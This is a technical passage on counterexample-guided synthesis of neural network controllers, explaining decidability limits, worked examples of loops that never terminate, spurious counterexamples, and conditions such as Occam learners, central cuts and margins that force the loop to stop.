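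Rounding makes a sufficient budget computable. With d coordinates of n binary digits each, there are about 2ᵈⁿ possible states, and a loop without outside input must repeat one within that many steps, so a budget of that many steps is enough. For a state of three 32-bit numbers, a simulation of that length would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

Disturbances complicate this argument, because a loop that returns to an old state may then go somewhere new. But if some sequence of disturbances leads to a bad state, the shortest such sequence never takes the loop through the same state twice, because removing the disturbances between the two visits would give a shorter one. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) uses this kind of argument to show that a similar question about networks with memory is in PSPACE.

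Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that verifying a single pass through a network against a linear specification is NP-complete with or without rounding. Rounding therefore does not make the problem easier. They also correct a common belief that rounding itself raises the difficulty to PSPACE, and attribute the increase in an earlier result to a richer specification language that can refer to individual bits.

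### What a time limit changes

SMC-ES evaluates each policy over a fixed number of steps, but the proofs with counter machines and Turing machines require unlimited time. With a fixed number of steps, the question is decidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers, and for polynomial plants with ReLU networks of a fixed size. So step 1 must depend on plants outside these classes.

Whether any starting state leads to failure is undecidable even with a time limit of one step, if the plant's rule can be any computable function. Let the starting state x be any non-negative whole number. Whatever the controller does, the next state is 1 if a given program halts within x steps, and 0 otherwise. This rule is computable, since we can run the program for x steps. If 1 is the only bad state, some starting state leads to failure exactly when the program halts. The time limit doesn't bound the search,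 because there are infinitely many starting states to check.

Bounding the starting states does not remove the problem if the answer must be exact, because the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on can stand for the whole numbers. The violation that reveals halting at step x can then be as small as 2⁻ˣ. A solver with a numerical tolerance η ignores violations that small, so it can always finish.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) also describes safety up to a time limit as undecidable for nonlinear plants, whatever the controller. Its method therefore computes a superset of the reachable states instead of the exact set.

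For some smooth networks, it is unknown whether reachability through the network is decidable. According to *Verisig* (2018), it is decidable with one hidden layer, and with more layers if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture concerns algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Bournez and colleagues call the hypotheses behind such results contested.

Step 1 is therefore true if "general nonlinear plants" includes rules like the one above. But the experiments of Curcio and colleagues run a simulator on digital computers for a limited number of steps, so there are only finitely many possible scenarios and parameter settings. A program could in principle settle the question by trying them all. The experiments need a budget because this would take far too long.

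### Whether hard instances are artificial

The undecidability proofs use networks designed to imitate computers, and many of these networks stop working after a tiny error. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, studies systems without this sensitivity. She calls a system robust if every state that can be reached with arbitrarily small errors can also be reached without errors.

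In the example plant, a gain of 1 keeps the state constant when there are no errors, so it cannot get from 1 to 1.5. But errors of 0.001 per step can carry it there in about 500 steps, and smaller errors only take longer, so this loop is not robust. With a gain of 2, every step sends the state to 0, so errors cannot accumulate.

Reachability is decidable for robust systems because a program can alternate between two searches. A simulation eventually shows that a state is reachable, and a search through smaller and smaller errors eventually finds one small enough that an unreachable state stays unreachable. If the permitted error also does not shrink too fast as the description of the states grows, the problem is in PSPACE. Blanc proves that it is PSPACE-complete under some further conditions. An engineer can use these results only after establishing that the closed loop is robust.

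Adding small random noise to every weight of a ReLU network does not make verification fast. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian that, even with this noise, no verifier that is always correct runs in polynomial expected time unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. This result concerns the time needed for a single pass, not undecidability.

Busy beaver research gives some evidence about programs that nobody designed to be difficult. To prove the value of S(5), Blanchard and colleagues had to decide whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. General methods decided all but 13, and nearly all of these methods looked for an invariant that rules out halting. The other 13 needed individual proofs. One of them enters its repeating cycle only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

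For some six-state machines, nobody knows how to determine whether they halt. To find S(6), mathematicians will have to solve a problem similar to the Collatz problem, which asks what happens when one repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1. In October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge presented an AI system that found and proved compact rules for 11 six-state machines. The rules describe many steps at once, but according to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), it is still unknown whether any of these machines halts.

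Hard instances can therefore be small and need no special design. But these figures come from a list of all small programs, and training selects controllers very differently, so they do not measure how often a trained controller is hard to verify.

### A claim based on Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) makes a stronger claim about what verifiers cannot do. It encodes an input, the system's output and a policy as one string x, where "policy" means a rule that the output must obey, not a controller. P(x) states that the output obeys the rule. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so a long random string has high complexity.

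His theorem concerns any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For all sufficiently large n, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If it could, a short program could go through the proofs until it found one of this form, and then print x. That program consists of a fixed amount of text plus about log n digits to specify n, so for large n it is shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

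This proof is correct, but it does not depend on P(x). Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that K(x) exceeds a certain limit. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant instance above a given complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier can prove P(x) without proving anything about K(x).

The example plant provides a counterexample. Suppose the input is a state in [−1, 1] with a million random digits, the output is the action −2 times that state, and the rule requires the next state to lie in [−1, 1]. The string has very high complexity, but simple arithmetic shows that the next state is 0. A computer can certify every compliant instance whenever it can check the rule directly, as it can here.

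A property that concerns unlimited time can be true but unprovable in a given theory. According to *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), for any standard theory, such as the usual axioms of set theory, some machine never halts but the theory cannot prove it. Otherwise, one could decide whether any machine halts by simulating it while searching for a proof that it never does.

Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine of this kind that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory and halts if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the theory cannot prove this. The construction of Bournez and colleagues turns the machine into a ReLU network with four neurons per layer. The resulting closed loop is safe if set theory is consistent, but a verifier would need stronger axioms than Zermelo–Fraenkel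 to prove the loop safe.

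## How a loop can run forever on an easy problem

Finding a safe gain for the plant x' = 2x + u is easy, because every gain from 1 to 3 works. Yet a counterexample loop can run forever on it, even if every call to the learner and the verifier returns a correct answer.

### Gains that approach 1

Suppose the learner always proposes the smallest non-negative gain that works for every state on its list. An engineer might prefer small gains because they need less force. The verifier may return any state in [−1, 1] from which the candidate fails.

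The list is empty at first, so the learner proposes a gain of 0. The verifier returns x = 0.8, because the next state would be 1.6, which is outside the interval. To keep a positive state x in the interval, the gain must satisfy (2 − θ)x ≤ 1, which means θ ≥ 2 − 1/x. For x = 0.8 the smallest such gain is 0.75, so the learner proposes that next. This gain moves 0.8 exactly to 1, so any larger starting state still leaves the interval, and the verifier returns 0.9.

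| Round | Candidate gain | Counterexample | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.95 | 1.056 |
| 4 | 0.947 | 0.975 | 1.026 |
| 5 | 0.974 | 0.9875 | 1.013 |

Each counterexample is half as far from 1 as the one before. The gains approach 1 but never reach it. Every gain below 1 is unsafe, so the verifier always returns another counterexample. A gain of 1 is safe, so this run converges to a solution but never terminates.

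A small change to either program would end the run. If the verifier returned x = 1 in the first round, the learner would propose a gain of 1 and the verifier would accept it. A learner that chose the middle of the permitted range would propose 2 after the first counterexample, and one that had to satisfy the specification with a small margin would exceed 1 after finitely many rounds.

Rounding would also end this run after about 50 rounds, because the computer cannot represent a number between the last counterexample and 1. But the verifier could take smaller steps and return 1 − 1/5, 1 − 1/6, 1 − 1/7 and so on. The gain would then take about a million rounds to come within a millionth of 1.

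*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) attributes possible non-termination to the uncountable set of parameters. A countable set is enough for non-termination, since every gain in the table is a fraction and the set of fractions is countable.

### Runs that approach a wrong value, or none

In the run above, an engineer could look at the gains, guess the limit and check it. This fails when the limit is wrong, as in an example from *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023). The model is θ − x, which must be non-negative for every x in [0, 1], so any θ of at least 1 works. The learner chooses the θ closest to 0 that fits its list.

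In round N, the verifier returns 1/2 − 1/(N + 2), which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each time, the learner raises θ to the newest counterexample. θ therefore stays below 1/2, and even θ = 1/2 would fail for every x above 1/2. The gain example can run in a similar way. If the verifier returned 0.8, 0.85, 0.875 and so on, always below 0.9, the gains would approach 0.889, which is unsafe.

Someone watching only the size of the reported violations would not notice the problem. In the θ − x example, the reported violations shrink steadily (1/6, 1/12, 1/20, 1/30 and so on), while the violation at x = 1, a point the verifier never returns, always exceeds 1/2.

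Some runs approach no value at all. Boetius and colleagues show this with the condition

ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x

Here θ = −1 works, because the second term is then 1 whatever x is. But the learner minimises ReLU(−θ), which is lower for any non-negative θ than for a negative one. It might start with θ = 0, for which x = 0 makes both terms zero. A non-negative θ must be at least 1 to rule out this counterexample, so the learner proposes 1. The verifier returns x = 1, the learner proposes 2, and θ keeps moving away from −1.

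This verifier returns the worst counterexample in every round, and the violation is always exactly 1. The run never ends because x can be arbitrarily large. Some large positive θ fits any finite list of counterexamples, but no such θ fits every x. If x had to lie between −10 and 10, the run would end at θ = 11.

The proof of the general result uses a related network with two parameters. On that network, some runs diverge, others converge to a solution without reaching it, and others stop because the learner happens to set one parameter to exactly zero. The learner's choices in all these runs are equally good by its objective, so whether the loop stops depends on how the learner breaks ties.

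### What is proved, disproved and open

In all the cases Boetius and colleagues distinguish, the learner must find parameters that satisfy its entire list of counterexamples in every round.

| Model | Inputs | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, network without activation functions | bounded region with flat sides | worst | yes |
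| Linear classifier, single ReLU neuron | box | worst, at a corner | yes |
| Neural network | bounded | worst | open |
| Neural network | unbounded | worst | no |
| Any model, even a linear one | even bounded | any | no |

The two positive results also assume simple specifications, in which a linear function of the output must be non-negative. The proofs use the fact that the worst input then lies at a corner of the region. Once a corner is on the list, every later candidate meets the specification there, so the verifier can return each corner only once. The loop must stop because a region has finitely many corners. In the gain example, the corners are −1 and 1, and the run ends in the second round if the verifier returns the worst state. This bound on the number of rounds can be very large, though, since a box with 20 inputs has more than a million corners.

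In a network with hidden layers, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move when the parameters change. For example, suppose the network ReLU(x − θ) + ReLU(θ − x) − θ, which equals |x − θ| − θ, must be non-negative for every x in [0, 1], and the learner always picks the θ closest to 1 that has not been ruled out. At θ = 1 the worst input is x = 1, which rules out every θ above 1/2. At θ = 1/2 the worst input is x = 1/2, which rules out every θ above 1/4. The parameter halves in every round and never reaches 0, the largest value that works.

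When the learner can adjust only one number, bounded inputs and worst counterexamples are therefore not enough to guarantee that the loop finishes. It is still an open question whether they are enough when the learner adjusts all the network's weights separately, as ordinary training does.

Later papers report no solution to the open case. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) repeats that the loop has no general guarantee of termination. In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues, citing the 2023 paper, wrote that repairing a controller by further training gives up any guarantee of termination or progress. Their own repair method terminates, but it uses a different kind of controller, which divides the state space into finitely many cells and assigns each cell one of finitely many actions.

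### Whether the worst counterexample is worth finding

Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, asked whether better counterexamples help in program synthesis. In one variant of the loop, the verifier always returns the smallest counterexample in some fixed order. They proved that this variant succeeds on exactly the same classes of programs as the ordinary loop.

This does not contradict the table, even though Boetius and colleagues regard worst counterexamples as a special case of smallest ones. The two papers study different questions. Jha and Seshia ask what the loop can achieve with a suitable learner, and their examples are whole numbers. Boetius and colleagues fix the learner's objective and allow real inputs. In the θ − x example, a learner free to jump to θ = 1 would succeed with any counterexamples. Using whole numbers also prevents some endless runs, because only finitely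 many whole numbers lie between a counterexample and the correct boundary.

Boetius and colleagues also compared the two kinds of verifier in experiments, by modifying one verifier so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or search for the worst one. They used both versions to repair networks that classify handwritten digits, networks that give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, and smaller networks that detect particle collisions and index databases.

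On the larger digit and aircraft networks, the loop usually needed fewer rounds when it used the worst counterexamples. But finding them took so long that stopping at the first counterexample was faster overall in most cases. On the smaller networks, the running times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds. A gradient-based falsifier was about ten times faster than the verifier that stopped early, and some of its counterexamples had larger violations.

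The experiments therefore showed no practical disadvantage in using arbitrary counterexamples, and the paper left open why the loop stops so often in practice. These networks were not closed-loop controllers, for which one counterexample can require simulating many steps.

Newer methods for controllers often look for a bad counterexample that need not be the worst. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) searches along gradients during training instead of using computationally heavy verifiers. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses an exact verifier to find counterexamples across the whole region, then moves each one to the worst violation nearby. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), the learner also trains on random points near each counterexample, so that the network corrects more than a single point. Adding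 random points would not end the run towards a gain of 1, because a random point almost never lands exactly on x = 1.

### When no candidate works

The runs so far had solutions that the loop failed to reach. In practice, the chosen class of candidates may contain no solution.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely case of a loop that can run forever on an easy problem. Its method computes the training loss over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves safety. On a two-dimensional benchmark with exponential dynamics, a network with a single linear layer produced no valid certificate within 10,000 training passes in any of 40 runs across four settings of the method. A network with two nonlinear layers succeeded in up to nine runs out of ten.

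The paper concludes that the linear network is not expressive enough. This is plausible, because a linear function of two variables can separate safe from unsafe states only along a straight line. But the failed runs do not prove it, because imprecise verification can also make runs fail. The deeper network failed in all ten runs at the coarsest setting, where the method encloses the certificate's boundary in a few large sets, but succeeded nine times with smaller sets.

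An exact learner can sometimes prove that no candidate works. In *Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems* (2023), the learner solves a convex problem, for which reliable algorithms exist. According to the paper, if this problem has no solution, the system has no quadratic Lyapunov function with a matching linear controller. The paper also notes that two numerical constants can affect whether the problem is solvable.

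Even an exact learner may never detect that a problem has no solution. Suppose a motor allows every gain below 1 but not 1 itself. No allowed gain is safe, yet for every finite list of states below 1, some allowed gain fits. The loop can therefore keep producing the same gains as before, 0.75, 0.889, 0.947 and so on, forever.

### When the learner forgets or gets stuck

A learner can also undo its own corrections. Boetius and Leue describe how this can happen with a safety critic, a network that predicts how close a policy will come to an unsafe state. With the critic, the learner doesn't have to simulate every change to the policy. But the critic's predictions can be wrong, so the method alternates between training the critic and training the policy.

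At first, the critic learns to recognise the original policy's failures, and the learner changes the policy to avoid them. The critic then trains on the new policy's failures and may stop recognising the old ones. If it does, the learner may return to the original policy, which the critic now rates as safe, and the cycle starts again. Boetius and Leue propose keeping the old unsafe trajectories in the critic's training data. They describe the cycle as a possibility and report no experiments.

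Other learners keep every counterexample but cannot find parameters that satisfy them all. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), counterexamples are hard to eliminate when a loop starts with poor parameters, and they accumulate until training fails. The paper therefore adds an earlier training stage to find better starting parameters.

A learner that follows gradients can stop changing its parameters. In the diverging ReLU example, the violation is 1 throughout a flat region, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for changing θ. A learner can also get stuck when its loss is zero. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) analyses this second case in a loop that trains certificates showing that trajectories move closer together. If the verifier requires a larger margin than the learner's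 loss does, a counterexample may leave the loss at zero. The parameters then stay the same, and the verifier rejects the same candidate again. The paper avoids this by tying the learner's margin to the verifier's requirement.

How often a learner gets stuck depends on the problem. Kranzlmüller and colleagues also tested FOSSIL, a tool that runs a counterexample loop, on 13 benchmarks, using ten random starting networks for each. FOSSIL succeeded every time on ten of the benchmarks, including a nine-dimensional one that needed only one round. On an eight-dimensional linear system, it needed 17 rounds on average and succeeded eight times out of ten.

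### When the verifier reports failures that do not exist

Many verifiers overestimate the range of states the closed loop can reach. In the example plant, a gain of 2 sends every state to 0. But if the verifier computes the ranges of 2x and the control action −2x separately for x in [−1, 1], it gets [−2, 2] for each. It then bounds their sum by [−4, 4] and reports a possible failure, because it treats the two terms as independent even though both contain the same x.

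If the verifier then returns the middle of the interval, x = 0, as a counterexample, the learner keeps its gain because the gain already works there. The verifier returns the same state again, and the loop can repeat forever even though the candidate is safe.

Splitting the interval into smaller boxes reduces the error. With boxes of width w, the calculated next state lies between −2w and 2w, so four boxes of width 1/2 are enough to verify the gain of 2.

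For real controllers, it can be hard to tell whether a reported failure could actually happen. Kresse and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated car that showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, but their verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The verifier passed the controller once their method had changed its action in 39 cells. The test runs had almost never visited several of these cells, so the failures reported there may have been rare but real, or due to overestimation.

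*Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, groups states into boxes and trains the controller to choose one action per box. When verification fails, it refines this abstraction by splitting the boxes where the failure occurred, then trains the controller again. Hyperlyve avoids spurious counterexamples by using an exact verifier, which is possible for the ReLU networks it covers.

### When a call never returns

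Splitting boxes does not always help. With a gain of 1, the next state equals the current one, so the gain is safe. But for the box from 1 − w to 1, the verifier calculates a next state of up to 2 − (1 − w) = 1 + w. This exceeds 1 for every positive w, so the verifier can keep splitting the last box forever. A learner that minimizes the gain will propose 1 if it receives x = 1 as a counterexample.

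A call can also run forever because the question is only semi-decidable. For example, Schilling and Zimmermann's search for failures may never end when the closed loop is safe.

Other calls end but take a long time. Kresse and colleagues ran counterexample loops to repair cruise controllers, using a different verifier for each of two types of network. The repair took 25 seconds on average with one verifier and about half an hour with the other. Someone who stopped the slower loop after ten minutes might have concluded that it was stuck.

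### What the log of a run reveals

Some loops report only that time ran out. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), for example, repeats training and verification until it succeeds or reaches a preset time limit, and counts a timeout as failure. Any of the causes above could produce a timeout. Logging each candidate, counterexample, loss and running time narrows down the cause.

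| Entry in the log | What an observer can conclude |
|---|---|
| An exact learner finds no candidate that fits the list | The class contains no solution |
| The candidate meets the specification at the returned state | The counterexample is spurious |
| An old counterexample fails again | The learner has forgotten it or cannot satisfy the list |
| The loss on the list stays above zero | The learner is stuck, or no candidate fits the list |
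| The learner satisfies every list, but new counterexamples keep arriving | The loop may be close to a solution, far from one, or working on a problem that has none |
| A call is still running | The observer knows which program is busy, but not whether it will finish |

Checking whether a counterexample is spurious requires a verifier that returns a single state and a specification that covers a limited number of steps. If the verifier returns a box of states instead, simulating a few of them can confirm a failure but cannot rule one out.

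If the parameters, the list and the internal state of both programs, including any random number generator, all match those of an earlier round, the run will repeat itself forever. This test cannot show that the run towards a gain of 1 is endless, because that run never repeats in exact arithmetic.

Further runs can help distinguish causes of failure that look the same in one log. FOSSIL succeeded in eight runs on the eight-dimensional system, so its two failures there were not caused by a lack of valid certificates. Similarly, the deeper network succeeded with smaller sets, so its earlier failures were not caused by a lack of suitable candidates. If every new run also fails, the cause remains unknown.

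## Conditions that force the loop to stop

In the endless run towards a gain of 1, each counterexample removed less than the one before. The loop must stop if every counterexample removes at least a fixed share of a bounded search space and the loop gives up once the remaining space is negligibly small. Termination proofs ensure this by limiting the candidates, choosing each candidate well, or demanding more of the candidates than the verifier checks, and each of these conditions has a drawback.

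### Finitely many candidates

Suppose a dial limits the gain of the example plant to multiples of 0.25 from 0 to 4. Nine of these 17 settings are safe and eight are not. Every counterexample removes at least the unsafe setting that produced it, so the verifier can return at most eight counterexamples. If it returns the same ones as before, 0.8 and 0.9, a learner that always chooses the smallest remaining gain proposes 0, 0.75 and then 1, which the verifier accepts.

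If the counterexamples remove every setting, this proves that no setting on the dial is safe. The dial may just be too coarse. A dial that offered only 0 and 4, for example, would have no safe setting, even though the plant has many safe gains.

On a digital computer, neural networks of a fixed size also form a finite class. But a network with 1,000 32-bit parameters has about 10⁹⁶³³ possible settings, so the guarantee that the loop will stop is useless in practice.

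### Simplest candidate first

The loop is also guaranteed to stop for some infinite classes. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) assumes that the class contains a solution, that the learner always proposes a candidate that fits its whole list, and that each counterexample rules out the current candidate but no solution.

These assumptions alone guarantee success only if the loop can complete infinitely many rounds and then run another, keeping every earlier counterexample. In the gain example, the infinite list 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and so on requires a gain of at least 1, so the next candidate would be 1, which is safe. No computer can complete infinitely many rounds, so the learner needs a better strategy.

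An Occam learner always proposes one of the simplest candidates that fit the list. If a solution exists, the learner must reach one, under any measure of simplicity that gives each candidate only finitely many others that are equally simple or simpler. A solution always fits the list, so the learner never proposes anything more complex than that solution. This leaves only finitely many candidates, and the learner never proposes the same one twice.

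For gains written as fractions in lowest terms, the measure could be the numerator plus the denominator. The learner starts with 0/1 and receives the counterexample 0.8, which leaves only gains from 0.75 to 3.25. The fraction with the smallest sum in that range is 1/1, so the run ends in the second round. Ordering the gains by size would not guarantee that the loop stops, because infinitely many fractions lie between 0 and 1.

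An Occam learner gives no advance bound on the number of rounds, because nobody knows how complex the simplest solution is. If the class contains no solution, the learner may run forever. On the motor that allows every gain below 1 but not 1 itself, it would keep finding more complicated fractions that fit.

The proofs so far would work even if the verifier only answered "no". Löding and colleagues also give a strategy that uses the information in the counterexamples. Suppose the learner must find a possibly unbounded interval of whole numbers, and each counterexample is a number that the interval must include or exclude. The learner first proposes the empty interval. If that is not a solution, the verifier must return a number that belongs to every solution, say 5.

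From then on, the learner proposes the largest interval that contains 5 and fits the list, starting with all whole numbers. If the verifier excludes 12, the learner proposes everything up to 11. Each later counterexample moves one end closer to 5 by at least 1, so the search must stop. Löding and colleagues prove this for boxes in any number of dimensions too. But with real numbers, the ends could move by smaller and smaller steps, as the gains did.

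### Cutting the space through its centre

Certificates usually have real-valued coefficients. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, bound the number of rounds for one such class. A control Lyapunov function is a Lyapunov function for a plant whose controller is still open: at every state except the resting point, some available action makes it decrease. The learner looks for one of the form

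V(x) = c₁g₁(x) + c₂g₂(x) + … + cᵣgᵣ(x)

where the functions g are fixed in advance and the learner adjusts the r coefficients c.

V is linear in the coefficients, though it may be a complicated function of the state. For example, c₁x² + c₂xy + c₃y² has the value c₁ + 2c₂ + 4c₃ at the state (1, 2). Requiring this value to be positive keeps only the coefficients on one side of a plane. Requiring V to decrease under a fixed action also restricts the coefficients to one side of a plane.

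For each counterexample, the learner still needs an action that should make V decrease. A demonstrator supplies one such action. The demonstrator is an existing controller that may be too slow for everyday use, such as one that plans 30 steps ahead each time it acts.

The coefficients that fit the list therefore form a region with flat sides. After each counterexample, the remaining region lies entirely on one side of a plane through the last candidate. This plane removes a large share of the region if the candidate was near the centre, whichever counterexample the verifier chose, but may remove only a sliver if the candidate was near a corner.

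Suppose the controller's only adjustable number is a gain between 0 and 100, and the gains from 1 to 3 are safe. The learner always proposes the centre of the gains that still fit, which here is their midpoint. Each counterexample removes at least half of the remaining gains but never a safe one, so the remaining range always has a length of at least 2. Six counterexamples would reduce it to less than 2, so the verifier can return at most five.

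Boetius and colleagues showed that a loop can run forever even on a linear model if the verifier may return any counterexample. Their learner minimises a fixed objective, which can keep its choices at the edge of the permitted region. A learner that chooses from the middle of the region avoids this.

### Which centre to use

In higher dimensions, a region has several kinds of centre. A cut through the centre of gravity leaves at most about 63 per cent of the volume, but this centre is very slow to compute. The centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region is quick to find, but a cut through it is not guaranteed to remove any fixed share of the volume. In a rectangle 100 units long and 1 unit wide, the largest ball may sit at one end, where a cut through its centre can remove as little as half a per cent.

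The largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region stretches along the rectangle, so its centre lies in the middle. In general, one can rescale the coordinates to turn this ellipsoid into a ball of radius 1. By a theorem of Fritz John, the whole region then lies within distance r of the ball's centre. The ellipsoid's centre is also much easier to compute than the centre of gravity, because finding it is a convex optimisation problem.

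Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan cite a theorem that a cut through this centre leaves at most a share 1 − 1/r of the region's volume. To get a bound on the number of rounds, suppose each coefficient starts between −Δ and Δ, and the loop gives up when the region's volume falls below that of a cube with half-width ρ. The volume starts at (2Δ)ʳ and is at most (1 − 1/r)ᵏ(2Δ)ʳ after k rounds. This falls below (2ρ)ʳ once k exceeds

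r × ln(Δ/ρ) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan found a quadratic function of four state variables, which has r = 10 coefficients, for a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside. With Δ = 100 and ρ = 0.001, the volume has to shrink by a factor of 10⁵⁰. Each round leaves at most 0.9 of it, so the loop needs at most 1,093 rounds (50 / −log₁₀(0.9) ≈ 1,092.7, rounded up).

One can instead track the volume of the largest ellipsoid, which is much easier to compute than the volume of the region. In this example it starts as a ball of radius 100, and the loop gives up when its volume is less than that of a ball of radius 0.001. An older theorem guarantees that each cut leaves at most 8/9 of the ellipsoid's volume. In November 2026, Zhou (2026), in *Sharp Volume Contraction of a Centrally Cut John Ellipsoid*, proved the exact worst case, which for r of at least 2 is

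½ × (r/(r − 1))^((r−1)/2)

For r = 10 this is 0.803, and 50 / −log₁₀(0.803) gives about 526 rounds. Zhou used large language models to help find and prove the result, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

| Centre | What the bound tracks | Largest share left | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ellipsoid | volume of the region | 0.9 | 1,093 |
| Largest ellipsoid | volume of the ellipsoid, older bound | 0.889 | 978 |
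| Largest ellipsoid | volume of the ellipsoid, exact bound | 0.803 | 526 |
| Centre of gravity | volume of the region | 0.632 | 251 |

The cut halves the old ellipsoid, but the new one can extend into parts of the region that the old one did not cover. In Zhou's two-dimensional example, the old ellipsoid is a circle of radius 1 inside a triangle. The new one is half as thick and √2 times as wide, so its area is about 71 per cent of the circle's.

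The share 1 − 1/r cannot be correct for very small r. For r = 2, it implies that at most half the area remains, but a cut through the centre of a triangle can leave 5/9. The figure of 526 is therefore better supported as well as lower. It requires the exact centre at every round, and Zhou leaves open how much an approximate centre would increase the figure.

### Why the loop has to give up

Without a smallest size ρ, the loop might go on cutting forever, because the region's volume can shrink towards zero without reaching it. When the loop gives up, it has shown only that the remaining region contains no ball of radius ρ, so it may have missed a solution. A function might still exist that works only with very precise coefficients, or that needs different actions from the demonstrator's. A faulty demonstrator can make the search fail, but it cannot make the verifier accept an invalid function.

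The size of the box affects the bounds only through the ratio Δ/ρ. Its absolute size matters less, because if V is a control Lyapunov function, so is 10V.

The class is also narrow, and even this class can be hard to verify. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan therefore use an approximate verifier that may reject valid functions. Its counterexamples are matrices that need not correspond to any state. The conditions on each matrix are still linear in the coefficients, and they exclude the current candidate. The learner adds the matrices to its list and the bound still holds, so they do not stall the loop as spurious counterexamples can. However, the search can miss valid functions that the approximate verifier would reject.

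In their experiments, choosing counterexamples with large violations reduced the number of rounds significantly, although it did not improve the proven bound.

### When one cut becomes several

The proof also requires the remaining region to be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) studies a problem where the region is not convex. A polyhedral function takes the largest of m linear functions at each state, so its graph consists of flat pieces. If the top piece violates the Lyapunov conditions at some state, the learner can correct that piece or raise one of the others above it.

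Each of these repairs leaves a convex region of coefficients, but the union of these regions may not be convex. The algorithm therefore explores a tree with one branch for each repair. Within each branch, it proposes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the region and stops when the region is too small, so every branch has a limited length.

The number of branches can still be enormous. For four pieces, two state variables, coefficients between −1 and 1 and a smallest radius of 0.001, the formula in the paper allows 413 levels and about 10²⁴⁹ nodes. The paper also proves that finding such a function, even one with two pieces, is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). Yet the search found an eight-piece function for one two-dimensional system in about 60 seconds. That run used the centre of the largest ball, which takes less computation but has weaker guarantees.

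### A margin between the learner and the verifier

The loop in the gain example can also stop without a central candidate. Suppose the learner again chooses the smallest gain that fits its list, but now requires the next state from each listed state to be within 0.95 instead of 1. The verifier still checks the original limit of 1.

| Round | Candidate gain | Counterexample | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
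| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.8125 | 0.921 | 1.094 |
| 3 | 0.969 | 0.985 | 1.016 |
| 4 | 1.035 | none | |

After the first round, the verifier again returns the state halfway between the start of the failing range and 1. This time, because of the margin, the learner's gain exceeds 1 after three counterexamples.

The run would also end with any other choice of counterexamples. If a candidate moves a listed state x to at most 0.95, it moves every positive state up to x/0.95 to at most 1, so the next counterexample must be more than 5 per cent larger than x. The first must exceed 0.5, since a gain of 0 doubles the state, and none can exceed 1. There are therefore at most 14 counterexamples. With a limit of 0.999 instead of 0.95, there could be 693.

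The margin can also make the loop miss a solution. Suppose the motor allows gains up to 1.02. Gains from 1 to 1.02 are safe, but after the third counterexample the learner requires a gain of at least 1.035, so it reports that no candidate exists. This result proves only that no allowed gain keeps all next states within 0.95.

*Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) uses a margin to search for polyhedral functions without limiting the number of pieces. The learner requires a minimum rate of decrease at its listed states and limits how elongated the function may be. The verifier checks only the ordinary Lyapunov conditions. A candidate that meets the stricter conditions at a listed state also meets the ordinary ones at all nearby states governed by the same linear rule.

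Each new counterexample must therefore lie at least a minimum distance from the earlier ones under at least one of the plant's linear rules. Because these rules are the same for large and small states, the algorithm can scale every counterexample to length 1. A surface of limited size can hold only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must stop.

In one example, the plant has two state variables and switches between two linear rules. The algorithm is proven to stop within about 2,900 rounds, and it found a polyhedral Lyapunov function after 27. When the required rate of decrease was doubled, it stopped after 20 rounds without finding one. Both results are correct, because the plant has a polyhedral Lyapunov function but none that meets the stricter requirement.

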